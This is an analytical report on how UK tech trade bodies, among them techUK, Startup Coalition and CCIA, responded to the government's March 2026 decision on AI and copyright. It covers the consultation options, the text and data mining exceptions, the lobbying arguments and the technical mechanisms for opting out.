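# How the UK tech industry responded to the government's March 2026 decision on AI and copyright

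## What did the government decide in March 2026, and what has it done since?

Generative AI systems learn to write text or make pictures from very large collections of existing work, much of it under copyright. British governments have been trying for several years to settle whether developers need permission to use copyrighted work. The UK government published its latest attempt, the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, on 18 March 2026. In it, ministers dropped their earlier preference for a rule that would have let developers train on protected works unless the owner opted out. They put no other rule in its place.

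Creative organisations had mostly opposed the opt-out rule. Two lobby groups, techUK (the main trade association of UK technology companies) and Startup Coalition (which represents startups), had pressed for a more permissive law and warned that AI investment would otherwise go abroad. How convincing that warning is depends largely on what the law already forbids and what ministers decided.

### How training makes copies

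AI developers copy works before they start training a model. To build a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other developers can adapt to many tasks, a developer gathers billions of items, often with web crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and save copies of them. Section 17 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the owner of a work control over copying it in any medium, so a developer who downloads a protected work onto a computer in the UK infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception covers the download.

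The developer then cleans the collection, removes duplicates and splits text into small units that the software can represent as numbers. This stage can produce further copies, and even a heavily compressed copy counts in law if it keeps the creative expression of the original. In the UK government's example of a cartoon mouse, any mouse may have ears, whiskers and a tail, but the particular way an artist shapes and combines them is protected expression. People disagree about whether the very reduced representations that image models train on preserve that much.

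During training, a language model repeatedly receives the start of a sentence and predicts the next word. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, according to how good each prediction was. One work among billions has little influence on the weights, which is why developers describe the finished model as a set of patterns. Google told the consultation that such models hold "learned relationships" and are not databases. Rights holders dispute this and have some evidence, since models sometimes memorise works that appear too often in the training data. In a case between the German music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, a Munich court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence of memorisation. People still argue over whether a trained model contains copies, but much less over whether somebody made copies while developing it.

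Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with further data, raises the same question on a smaller scale and may be more pressing for Britain. Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their foundation models outside the UK, usually in the United States. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place applies. Many British developers fine-tune these foreign models on specialist data in the UK, where they are subject to UK law.

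### What the law already allows

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data to find patterns, and the government treats AI training as one use of it. A TDM exception permits the copying involved without the copyright owner's consent. The UK has had one since 2014, in section 29A of the 1988 Act, and the Intellectual Property Office's official guidance, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), sets out its terms. Researchers may copy any kind of protected work for computational analysis if the research is non-commercial and they already have lawful access to the work, for instance through a subscription. Publishers cannot remove this permission by contract, but they may take reasonable steps to keep their networks secure and stable.

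A university team may therefore mine the journals its library pays for. A company that does the same to build a product may not.

The limits of section 29A are less clear. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, told the UK government that the exception could cover certain AI training activities but not the whole life of a model. RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, wanted guidance stating that anyone who trains a model under the exception must get licences before commercialising it. Some developers have also relied on section 28A, which permits temporary copies such as those a web browser makes to display a page. These copies must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process and have no independent economic significance. The British Copyright Council argued that these conditions plainly exclude commercial crawling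 and storage for generative AI. It is therefore safest for a commercial developer copying works in the UK to assume that it needs a licence.

### Four options and 11,520 responses

Ministers had tried to loosen this before. Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, write that the government first planned a broad exception for commercial TDM with no opt-out, but the plan collapsed in 2023 after a backlash from the creative industries, and an attempt to broker a code of practice also failed. The next attempt was a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and offered four options. The science and culture departments (DSIT and DCMS) restated the options in their *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) and gave the share of online respondents who backed each. The March report gave a second set of shares that also counts preferences in emailed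 responses.

| Option | What would happen to the law | Online responses | Online and emailed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it stays as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | Stronger copyright, with licences required in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | A broad TDM exception, with no opt-out | 0.5% | no figure, but the lowest of the four |
| 3 | A TDM exception with an opt-out and transparency measures | 3% | 3% |

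A further 1.5% of online respondents gave no preference.

The government favoured Option 3 at the time. It resembled European Union law and would have let developers copy any work they had lawful access to, for any purpose including AI training, unless the owner had reserved the rights in a form that software can read. One existing way to do this is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists what crawlers should not access.

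Options 0 and 1 differ less than their labels suggest. UK law already gives copyright owners extensive rights with few exceptions, and the UK government accepted that copyright law would stay much the same under option 1. Most supporters of option 1 wanted disclosure added, so that they could find out who had used their work and enforce their existing rights. On that reading, about nine in ten respondents wanted to keep the existing requirement for permission.

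These figures are not a representative poll, because they come from people and organisations that chose to respond. The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. More than 3,000 followed templates circulated by interested groups or individuals. The Intellectual Property Office had about 80 officials read all the responses without the help of AI, which guards against miscounting but does not make the respondents representative. The figures are good evidence that creators were alarmed and well organised, but poor evidence of what the public wanted or what would be best for the economy. DSIT and DCMS acknowledged that the large response from creators partly explained the result, and reported that most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 3 or option 2.

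Support for option 3 was shaky even in that sector. Several foundation model developers argued that if opting out were easy, so many copyright owners would do it that the exception would make little difference. Creators, by contrast, feared that opting out would be too hard for most of them.

While the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament in mid-2025, the House of Lords tried to add provisions to give copyright owners more information about how their works were used in AI training. The peers lost, but the government promised a report and an impact assessment within nine months as a concession to get the bill through, according to *Unfinished works* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Sections 135 and 136 of the resulting Act made the promise a legal duty. Ministers had to assess all four options and make proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure,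 licensing and enforcement, but they did not have to pick an option.

### What the March report settled

The government did not choose an option. The decisive sentence is narrow: a broad exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward". The science department went further in a written statement the same day, the UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), announcing that the government no longer had a preferred option.

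Ministers proposed not to take option 2 forward "at this time" and declined the parts of option 1 that would have changed the law. They left sections 28A and 29A unchanged because they considered neither a significant obstacle to licensing. They also refused for now to extend UK copyright rules to models trained abroad, because some providers might leave the British market or release products there late and with features missing. The law on such models therefore remains as the court interpreted it in Getty Images v Stability AI. The court held that a model trained abroad can in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contains copies of protected works, and the judge found no evidence that the image model Stable Diffusion did. That judgment was under appeal at the time of the March report.

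What remains is option 0, in force because nothing has replaced it. Ministers did not adopt it as a policy.

The rest of the March report mostly lists issues to monitor. The UK government offered to work on best practice for disclosure and technical standards, and possibly legislate later. It proposed not to intervene in the licensing market "at this stage". The report's firmest proposal for changing the law is to remove the special protection that UK law has given since 1988 to works a computer generates without a human author.

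The government left much undecided, including whether to create a narrower copyright exception. Several respondents had suggested one for scientific research, or for public-interest uses such as detecting harmful content online. Under the version the government sketched, a scientist could fine-tune a model on research papers, but the exception would not cover training a general-purpose model or copying songs for a model that makes competing music. Officials expected it to mainly benefit small British firms and individual developers. A less popular idea was a broad exception that developers would pay for through a levy or a compulsory licence, as India has proposed. Ministers promised to gather evidence on alternatives but did not commit to any.

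The government waited mainly because it lacked evidence and because the response had been hostile. It did not know whether copyright reform would bring significant AI investment to Britain, or how much the country would gain if it did. Its accompanying impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only illustrates the likely costs and benefits. The government also did not know how copyright affects firms that use AI but don't build it. It could not forecast how many works owners would withhold under option 3, and the option's effects depend almost entirely on that number. If most owners opted out, developers would still need licences for most of what they wanted, but if few did, option 3 would work much like option 2. The effect on paid licensing was also uncertain, because most training would probably continue in the countries with the most permissive rules.

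The government is also waiting for courts and regulators in other countries. More than 70 copyright cases had reportedly begun in the United States, most of them involving fair use, the American doctrine under which judges decide case by case whether unlicensed copying is lawful. The EU's top court was considering a question about the European exceptions. Ministers also wanted to see how the EU's new disclosure rules worked and how the licensing market grew, although firms publish little about their deals. The UK government named no date by which it would know enough, and litigation on this scale can run for years.

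### Four workstreams, two dates

The written statement did contain a work programme. In it the science department announced four pieces of work:

- **Digital replicas**, meaning AI imitations of a person's voice or face: a consultation, to open in summer 2026.
- **Labelling of AI-generated content**: a taskforce on best practice, with an interim report in autumn 2026.
- **Creator control and transparency**: a review of the tools that let creators control their work online, including best practice on disclosure by AI developers. No date.
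- **Independent creatives**: a working group on whether government should help small creative organisations license their work. No date.

Nothing on this list would give AI developers a new right to copy. The UK Parliament statement offered the AI sector mostly money, including £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to build British AI businesses and £1 billion for publicly owned supercomputers. It also mentioned a Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural material. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that a working pilot platform should be ready by summer 2026.

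The government's next official statement was its 15 May reply to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had recommended in March that ministers keep the permission requirement and help a licensing market grow. Slaughter and May judged in *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* that the reply largely repeated the government's March report. The committee had asked ministers to explicitly rule out a broad text and data mining exception, but they did not. They confirmed that the replicas consultation would come in summer and the labelling report in autumn, and again gave no timeframe for the creator-control review.

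Accounts of the reply differ on whether the government had already set up the labelling taskforce. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) reports that it had, while Slaughter and May said the government had yet to do so. Later correspondence fits Slaughter and May's version better.

The departments then changed. The science and culture departments had been jointly leading the work on AI and copyright, according to the UK Parliament transcript of an earlier committee hearing. In July Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister with a seat at Cabinet. World IP Review covered the appointment in *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*, a headline that reflects the trade press's worry. In September the chair of the Commons science committee addressed a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026),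 to him at both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan (2026) used only the Cabinet Office's address when he wrote to another committee later that month. The culture department, meanwhile, had added "Digital" to its name, and Hansard's *Topical Questions* (2026) shows Lisa Nandy answering for it in November.

The enlarged business department signed the government's next statement on the subject, a reply to a petition, on 27 August. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, on Parliament's website, had called for a law obliging AI developers to disclose the protected works they train on, and had passed the 10,000 signatures at which the government must respond. The reply showed some movement, as the department said it would consider a statutory duty of disclosure as part of the creator-control review, for which officials were consulting creators,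 developers and technical experts. The department also wrote that it was "establishing" the working group for independent creators, five months after the announcement. It repeated that the government would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable.

On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, to ask which minister and department now had the lead (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the replicas consultation would open, how far the government had got in setting up the labelling taskforce, whether the interim report would still come in the autumn, and when the creator-control review would appear. She requested answers by 30 October, but no reply seems to be public.

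The government published the March report and the impact assessment on the day of the statutory deadline. It missed its summer date for the digital replicas consultation, which Dinenage was still waiting for in mid-October. The labelling report is due in autumn, which ends on 21 December at the latest, but as of 5 December the government does not appear to have published it. The government set no dates for the creator-control review or the working group.

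## Who spoke for the tech industry, and what did they say?

The largest AI companies left much of the public argument to trade bodies. Two Commons committees invited Google and OpenAI to a joint hearing on AI and copyright in February 2025, but both companies declined because the government's consultation was still open. Vinous Ali, deputy executive director of Startup Coalition, told MPs at the hearing that startups wanted option 2, the broad copyright exception with no opt-out (Culture, Media and Sport Committee and Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

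Ali also gave evidence to the House of Lords that December, alongside Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, and Matthew Sinclair, head of the London office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade body. These three made most of the statements that follow.

### Members, supporters and money

techUK has almost 1,200 member companies, and they don't all want the same thing. Walker told the Lords that many of them own significant rights themselves, in entertainment, sport or scientific journals. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) he also said that members differed most over how much developers should disclose about their training data. techUK therefore has a reason to sound moderate that a club of AI developers would not have.

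Members' own lobbyists help form techUK's positions. Its Public Policy Group is a forum where senior public affairs staff discuss current policy and build "industry consensus". Any member can join, though a company with a large policy team can probably make more use of it than a startup with none.

Trade associations usually rely on subscriptions for income, but it is unclear how much of techUK's income comes from the big American AI companies. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for limits on lobbying, includes "Tech UK" in its *lobby network top 20*, a list of organisations with which 20 top companies declared links in the EU's transparency register. This suggests that techUK has some very large corporate members, but it is poor evidence of who influences its position on copyright.

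In evidence to Parliament on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, Startup Coalition described itself as an independent advocacy group, founded by entrepreneurs, with more than 4,000 startups and investors "in our community". Ali told MPs there were about 4,000 startups "within our ecosystem". Neither phrase means that these firms were paying members or had agreed a view on copyright. At least one of them had other priorities. James Smith sat next to Ali at the February 2025 hearing and said that Startup Coalition also represented his startup, Human Native AI, a marketplace where AI developers could buy licensed data. He asked the government to put more effort into supporting licensing.

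Startup Coalition, formerly Coadec (the Coalition for a Digital Economy), has lobbied since 2010. According to The Register's *Why DOES Google lobby so much?* (2012), Google helped set up Coadec and sponsored its first major piece of work, a 2011 report on copyright. In the report's survey of small and medium-sized digital businesses, 66% thought UK copyright was fair and 10% did not, while 72% disagreed that it stopped them innovating and 7% agreed. Coadec still devoted pages of the report to investors and founders who wanted the law changed. Its founder, the journalist Mike Butcher, would not tell The Register how much Google had contributed.

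The Register's article is openly hostile and 14 years old. It can't establish who funds Startup Coalition today, which is unclear, and the survey long predates generative AI.

What British AI startups do may matter more than who founded their lobby group. Startup Coalition has compiled an index of the 1,000 UK AI startups and scaleups that have raised the most money. According to Burges Salmon's *The Startup Coalition's new AI Index*, it concluded that the country's strength is in applications, with business services, financial services and health the largest groups. Such firms mostly build AI into products. Some will need to fine-tune a model on protected material in Britain, and the present law is a real obstacle for them. Few are likely to train a large general-purpose model from scratch. Startup Coalition also campaigns on issues other than copyright. Computer Weekly has reported its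 proposals on corporation tax and on the shares that universities take in spinout companies, and Ali called the UK "a global powerhouse for AI innovation" in that context.

American companies also lobbied in their own names. Microsoft asked the Lords committee for a copyright exception covering commercial text and data mining (TDM), and cited Singapore, Japan, the United States and the EU as examples. The journalist James O'Malley reported in *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position*, in spring 2026, that Microsoft had also hired a consultancy, Public First, to argue publicly for looser rules. Ali and Walker cite the same four places as Microsoft, but this doesn't show that Microsoft supplied the argument, since anyone who wanted a TDM exception would cite them.

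### Asking Parliament to wait

In 2025 techUK mainly asked for time. When the House of Lords tried to add disclosure duties to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, techUK objected to "piecemeal, late-stage amendments" and called the bill "fundamentally the wrong vehicle" for such a complicated subject. It argued that the government had not yet finished its own work on copyright, so Parliament should let it come back with a complete proposal.

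techUK repeated this in a letter to Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and said it was ready to work with all sides on a solution. Startup Coalition wanted Parliament to pass the bill "as originally introduced". Its written evidence did not mention copyright at all. It cared about the bill's provisions on Smart Data, which let customers share the information that a bank or an energy supplier holds about them with other companies. In practice, though, a bill passed as introduced would have been a bill without the copyright amendments.

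The procedural argument was reasonable but also convenient, because the amendments would have put new duties on developers without giving them any new right to copy. But waiting worked against the industry as the government moved away from option 3. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* noted that as early as May 2025, sources close to Kyle were describing option 3 as only one of several possibilities. At the December hearing, Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, told Walker that the government had "had a reset and moved on". He replied that option 3 was still a relevant way forward.

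### The warning of 11 March

The Lords committee published its report on 6 March 2026. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the peers thought the problem was developers' widespread unlicensed use of protected work and the lack of information about that use, rather than outdated copyright law. They advised against a new exception with an opt-out and wanted a legal duty to disclose training data.

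techUK (2026) answered five days later, in the sharpest statement it made during these weeks. The recommendations, it wrote, would "significantly restrict" training and fine-tuning in the UK. Developers would do that work in countries with more permissive rules. Because training needs a great deal of computing power, Britain would also lose some of the demand that pays for data centres, and would end up as "primarily a deployment market for models trained elsewhere". Creators would gain nothing from this, techUK argued, since foreign developers would go on training on material available worldwide. It also pointed to a tension in the committee's own position: the peers wanted Britain to have sovereign AI models, meaning models under national control, and yet they would make such models harder to build.

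Walker was harsher. He accused the committee of imagining that UK copyright could exist "in splendid isolation from the rest of the world", and predicted that American courts would end up deciding the legal framework. He also complained that the committee had said explicitly that it did not want to hear about other countries' approaches. The transcript partly supports this. Baroness Keeley repeatedly cut off answers about foreign law and told the witnesses to keep to the UK's. But the witnesses still said a good deal about the United States, Japan and the EU, and committee members themselves asked about Japan's licensing deals and the EU's disclosure rules.

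techUK's reply was less careful in describing the government's proposals. It described option 1 as clarifying the scope of "the current protection" and option 2 as removing protection for computer-generated works. Those descriptions seem to belong to a separate question in the same consultation, about works without a human author. This was presumably a slip, but anyone relying on techUK's summary would not have learned that stronger copyright was one of the options, or that most respondents had chosen it.

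techUK was at least plain about what it wanted. It asked for a framework "anchored around a TDM exception", alongside which a market in licences could develop. On that market it agreed with the peers that the government should not rely on a single marketplace. It also complained that Britain had "remained in limbo" while ministers delayed their decision. The previous year techUK had urged Parliament to give ministers more time. The two positions are compatible, since techUK had asked for time to produce a proposal and no proposal had come, but the delay was partly of its own asking.

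### The City AM article

A week later, on the day of the government's announcement, Ali and Walker made their case together in City AM, a London business newspaper. They wrote *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI* before they knew the outcome. It begins by saying the government will update Parliament "today", and it appeals to ministers more than it responds to them. City AM disclosed the pair's connection to techUK and Startup Coalition by printing their job titles at the foot of the article. The article is not independent support for those groups, because the same two people spoke for them.

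Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Britain has a long record of invention, from the first algorithm in 1843 to the World Wide Web in 1989 and AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. It owes that record to policies that gave inventors room to work.
2. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 set out to keep Britain among the leaders, and the plan depends on getting copyright right.
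3. The United States, Japan, Singapore and even the EU already have copyright rules that suit AI developers better.
4. British AI startups raised around $8 billion in the previous year, about a third of all the venture capital that went into UK technology firms. The country could squander this momentum.
5. Investment recovered because stability returned and founders felt confident enough to build.
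6. Ministers don't have to choose between creators and technology companies, because Britain needs both to succeed.
7. The government should therefore adopt a "pro-innovation framework" that at least matches what competitors offer. Otherwise startups will be at a disadvantage and investment will go elsewhere.

The historical examples are the weakest part of the argument. Tim Berners-Lee is British, but he invented the web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. AlphaFold came from DeepMind, a London company that Google already owned. These examples are evidence of British talent, but they have no obvious bearing on whether British copyright policy helps or hinders invention.

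The investment figures count against the conclusion, because startups raised that $8 billion under the same copyright law that Ali and Walker describe as a handicap. Startups might have raised more under a looser law, or investors might have been counting on reform. But the argument depends on copyright affecting where investors put their money, and the article gives no evidence that it does. If founders mainly want settled rules, that is as much a reason to promise to leave the law alone as to change it quickly.

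Ali and Walker never say what their "framework" would contain. Copyright owners would get "mechanisms to express their rights", which might mean an opt-out that binds developers or something much weaker. Ali and Walker probably had to be vague because they had supported different policies. Ali had asked for a broad exception at both parliamentary hearings, while Walker had defended option 3, which included an opt-out and disclosure measures. Both could sign an article asking ministers to match Britain's competitors because those competitors' rules vary enough to fit either position.

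The opinions City AM published did not divide neatly by industry. Its *copyright* page lists an article by Ed Vaizey, a former Conservative culture minister, who argued that copyright is "not a brake on innovation" but the market mechanism that turns British creativity into investment. He put the music industry's contribution to the economy at around £8 billion. In July 2025, the newspaper printed a column by the record producer Sir Robin Millar, who defended AI training by comparing a ban on it with a ban on reading.

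City AM's news report on the decision, *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash*, was fairly balanced. The backlash in the headline came from the creative industries, and the report explained their objections and then the uncertainty that AI firms now faced. It also included Startup Coalition's reaction.

### Disappointment and an offer to help

That reaction was mild. Ali called it "disappointing that a more concrete way forward hasn't yet been found", but added that "we commend the government's determination to get this right". Ali still wanted a solution that would let British startups compete with rivals in "more enabling environments", but did not repeat the warning that investment would flow elsewhere.

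techUK published its own response on 19 March. The headline of techUK's *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026) puts a kinder construction on events than the opening line, which complains that the UK has "once again" failed to find a definitive way forward. In techUK's view the government had "effectively parked" the question of text and data mining and turned to narrower issues where it hoped for quicker progress. techUK accepted that the four new workstreams dealt with important matters, and doubted whether ministers would find agreement on those any easier to reach. Walker said the announcement "must be used as an opportunity to reset", and that techUK remained committed to working with the government and others.

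Eight days earlier he had spoken of a recipe for national dependence. But techUK's demand had hardly changed. It still wanted Britain to "at least match" its competitors' exceptions or fair use provisions, and still said that failing to do so would hold the country back.

techUK's warning shifted slightly between 11 and 19 March. At first it was mostly about training and the data centres that go with it. By 19 March it gave equal weight to adoption, the use of AI across the economy, and Walker tied copyright to the government's aim of leading the G7 in adopting AI. Adoption is a more popular cause than the interests of model developers, but it is less closely linked to copyright. techUK had earlier said that without an exception Britain would become a market for models from abroad, and British companies would presumably adopt those. The argument is stronger for firms that want to adapt a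 model on protected material than for firms that buy a finished product.

The most likely explanation for techUK's softer tone is that its two statements had different targets. On 11 March it wanted ministers to reject a committee's advice. By 19 March ministers had declined to adopt that advice in full, had left a future exception open, and were about to start work on disclosure and labelling that would directly affect techUK's members. techUK therefore had reason to stay on good terms with ministers. The decision was also not much of a surprise, because the government had been backing away from option 3 for some time.

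### "AI maker, not AI taker"

People on nearly every side used the same slogan. Ali told the Lords in December that Britain had to decide "whether we want to be makers or takers". In its reply of 11 March, techUK said policymakers had to choose whether the UK would be "an AI maker or an AI taker", and Walker said the committee's recommendations would guarantee that it became a taker. In City AM, he and Ali attributed the ambition to be an AI maker to the Prime Minister and suggested that companies would now judge the government by it. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, also said that the UK "must be an AI maker, not an AI taker" when she announced the decision that same day.

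The lobbyists' phrase about makers and takers is almost useless as a test of copyright policy because it does not specify what Britain is supposed to make. That is also why Kendall could use it while disappointing them. For techUK, a maker is a country where developers train models. Kendall put the slogan next to praise for the creative industries as "one of our greatest exports", and evidently thought it compatible with leaving copyright law as it was. Startup Coalition's own index adds a further complication. If Britain's strength lies in applications, many of its most successful AI companies may be building on models trained abroad, and it is hard to say whether that makes them makers or takers.

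### Blunter voices

CCIA was much less diplomatic. In a statement on 18 March, CCIA (2026) quoted Sinclair as saying that the government's plans for AI would "simply not be credible" if it kept "the worst copyright regime for AI training of any major economy". He also accused ministers of raising the prospect of making it worse. CCIA read the four workstreams as a sign of more regulation to come, whereas techUK had called them important issues. It also contrasted the decision with a speech the Chancellor had given in support of AI the day before.

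CCIA's membership may explain some of the difference. *Innovation or irrelevance*, a critical account of technology lobbying from the Dutch research organisation SOMO, lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta among its members. An American trade body with such members has less need than techUK to keep British publishers and broadcasters content. Even so, Sinclair described those harmed as "British researchers, scientists, and startups". His language was strong, but he asked the government to "return to a meaningful compromise", which was not obviously a bigger demand than techUK's.

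The industry had sympathisers outside the trade bodies. Before the decision, the think tank Onward argued in *Permission to learn* that major developers, including British ones, train their models abroad because the UK has no clear exception for commercial training. Onward saw promise only in option 2 and a carefully designed version of option 3.

O'Malley, writing the month after the announcement, argued that Britain should let AI companies train on copyrighted work. He earns his living from a newsletter and admitted to a direct interest in people continuing to pay for human writing. Copyright has worked across borders, he said, because treaties such as the Berne Convention of 1886 commit countries to recognise one another's protections, but no such agreement exists for AI training. If a British book is available in a country that permits training, a developer there can use it whatever Parliament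 decides, and a middle-sized power has little hope of persuading the United States and China to change their rules. He argued that restricting training would therefore lose Britain investment without protecting its creative workers from competition with AI. He thought the country should try to capture the gains and spend some of them on subsidising the arts.

O'Malley is persuasive about the limits of British law, since the March report itself expected most training to continue in the most permissive countries. His case that Britain would gain much by joining them is weaker. His main example is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Ministers and the Mayor of London were trying to attract the company, and he thought it would be less likely to move its headquarters to a country where training could get it into legal trouble. But a company can have its headquarters in London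 and train its models abroad, as several British developers already do.

O'Malley also insists that the choice is binary, comparing it with the argument over where to put the post-Brexit customs border in Ireland. The comparison makes the problem look simpler than it is. The EU's opt-out falls between the two extremes, as would a research exception or a levy. His headline calls the government's stance the worst possible, but he also cites the impact assessment's view that compulsory licensing (option 1) could slow the development and use of AI across the economy. If so, choosing option 1 would have been worse, by his standards, than doing nothing.

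Neither techUK nor Startup Coalition appears to have made a prominent public statement on copyright between April and early December 2026, even though they could have responded to the government's replies of May and August. They may have moved their lobbying into private meetings, since there was no new exception to argue over and officials were already consulting developers. This is still a little odd, because in March both organisations had described the matter as urgent, and Walker had said that the UK could not afford to leave it unresolved.

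## What change in copyright law did the industry want?

The "pro-innovation framework" was a copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM) that would cover commercial use. The industry was divided over whether copyright owners should be able to opt out of it.

techUK's demand for a framework "anchored around a TDM exception" excludes options 0 and 1, since commercial developers would still need licences under both. It fits option 2, the broad exception, and option 3, the exception with an opt-out. The request in City AM that Britain keep pace with its competitors fits the same two. Option 3 would roughly match the EU, but matching Singapore would take something like option 2. The European rules may also change. Allied For Startups' *Making Europe's copyright framework work for innovation* (2026) is a submission to a review of the directive that contains the EU's opt-out.

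Ministers could also have kept Ali and Walker's promise of "mechanisms to express their rights" under either option 2 or option 3. A photographer can already put a notice on her website telling AI crawlers to keep away, and she could still do so under option 2, but the notice would have legal force only under option 3. Ali and Walker didn't say which kinds of notice would count, or what would happen to works that developers had already collected.

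techUK also kept asking for "clarity". There are real doubts at the edges of the law, for instance about models trained abroad, but the position of a company that downloads protected works in Britain for commercial training is fairly clear. Ed Newton-Rex, who worked in generative AI for more than ten years and now runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights, told the Communications and Digital Committee that ministers had promoted an uncertainty that did not exist. An act of Parliament confirming that developers need licences would be perfectly clear, and techUK would have hated it. techUK's own account of the law contained a mistake. techUK wrote that the UK allows mining for non-commercial research "or" where the user gives sufficient acknowledgement. In fact the acknowledgement is an extra condition on researchers, and companies can't use it as a second route.

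### Who would have settled for an opt-out

techUK set out its position most fully as the government's consultation closed. Walker and Verseckaite (2025), in *AI, creativity, and copyright*, wrote that option 2 would give Britain's AI sector the strongest competitive advantage. Option 3 was "a big compromise for the tech sector" and the very minimum Britain needed to stay competitive. They could accept it on conditions. Software had to be able to detect an opt-out at the moment it collected the data, and the law had to define the "reasonable efforts" it expected of developers. They also wanted no UK copyright duties on models trained abroad. When Walker defended option 3 before the Lords that December, he was therefore defending techUK's second choice.

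Startup Coalition did not offer that compromise. It told the government that only option 2 would bring the UK closer to other countries "going for gold in the AI race", and that the other options would entrench the advantage of the "tech giants" over startups. Its reasoning is plausible, because a large company can pay lawyers, buy licences or train its models abroad, while a firm of six people will struggle to do any of these.

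In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI made much the same argument on its own behalf, counting itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that an opt-out would hurt, though the document also mentioned a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI accepted some limits on the broad exception. Developers would have to use lawfully obtained copies, could not pass those copies on or use them for anything else, and would take reasonable steps to stop their models producing infringing output. Like other developers, OpenAI feared that an easy opt-out would leave them little material to use. It added that option 3 would obstruct uses that don't compete with creators, such as spam detection and climate modelling.

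Microsoft proposed an opt-out that would apply only to the training of generative AI. Its best example in support of this limit was a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse. Developing the tool involved copying other people's photographs to make digital fingerprints of them, and hardly anyone would want an opt-out to interfere with that.

In its other, more important condition, Microsoft suggested that Parliament legislate for the exception and leave the opt-out to industry standards, which developers would follow as they now follow robots.txt. A developer who ignored an opt-out would then be breaking a convention but perhaps not the law. Microsoft's proposal resembles option 3, but depending on the drafting it could be much closer to option 2.

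Google backed a modified option 3 with a separate exception for research. Anthropic preferred option 2, as did OpenUK, which represents the open-source technology business. OpenUK's *UK Government Copyright and AI Consultation* (2025) argued that only sizeable companies could manage opt-outs, and that if the government created them anyway, ignoring one should not count as infringement.

Some people in the technology sector, including Newton-Rex, wanted no new exception. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which includes AI businesses as well as rights holders, argued in its *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025) that strong copyright law is central to innovation in generative AI. In later evidence to the Lords, it urged ministers to consult British AI firms, including its own members, and "not just a handful of the biggest firms". It is unclear how many AI firms belong to the Coalition. AI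 firms that pay for their training data also have an interest in opposing an exception, because it would let their rivals use similar material for free. Newton-Rex said he knew of cases where investors had turned companies down for this reason.

### How an opt-out would work

There are roughly three places to put the machine-readable signal that option 3 depends on.

The oldest tool for controlling crawlers is the robots.txt file at the root of a website. Some crawlers read this file first and follow it, but compliance is voluntary, and some operators use unlabelled crawlers to avoid being recognised. Sites can therefore add a technical barrier. In July 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, launched a service that by default blocks AI crawlers from the sites it hosts.

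With robots.txt, site owners also have to list crawlers by name, and new ones keep appearing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a version that would let a site allow or refuse whole categories of use, so a newspaper could allow search engines and refuse AI training in one instruction. Many publishers care most about AI tools that look up web pages to answer a user's question, but according to the UK government, the IETF group had still not agreed by March 2026 on how to treat them.

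An owner can instead attach the signal to the work itself. Image, text and music files can carry information about who made them and what others may do with them. This information stays with the file when somebody copies it to another site, but it is easy to lose. The Association of Photographers told the government that platforms frequently strip such data from pictures when users upload them. A newer approach, the International Standard Content Code, generates an identifier from the content of the file, so an owner could link a reservation to the identifier instead of relying on a removable label.

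The third place is a central register, which developers would check before training. The European Commission has paid for a feasibility study. A register could cover works already in a training dataset, regardless of what signals they carried when they were collected. But someone would have to build and run it, and enough owners and developers would have to use it.

The industry mostly preferred the first method. Google told the government that site owners understood robots.txt and could use it to get what they wanted, and Meta also supported it. But OpenUK thought robots.txt was too crude to be a complete solution, because it applies to parts of a website and cannot distinguish between the individual works on a page.

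### Copies the owner doesn't control

The creators' main objection concerns works on other people's websites. Newton-Rex, who also composes choral music, described his own case to the Communications and Digital Committee. Choirs buy his sheet music, perform it, and sometimes record and broadcast it. They don't need to contact him first, so he may not know that a recording exists. He also has no access to the website that hosts it, and nothing on his own site will stop a crawler from copying the recording there.

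The same work can also appear on two websites with opposite instructions. BILETA, an association of academics who study law and technology in Britain and Ireland, called the resulting risk "opt-out shopping", in which a developer collects a work from whichever site permits it. The government's consultation had not said who would be responsible for preventing this. BILETA too preferred option 2, which put it at odds with the creative industries on the main question.

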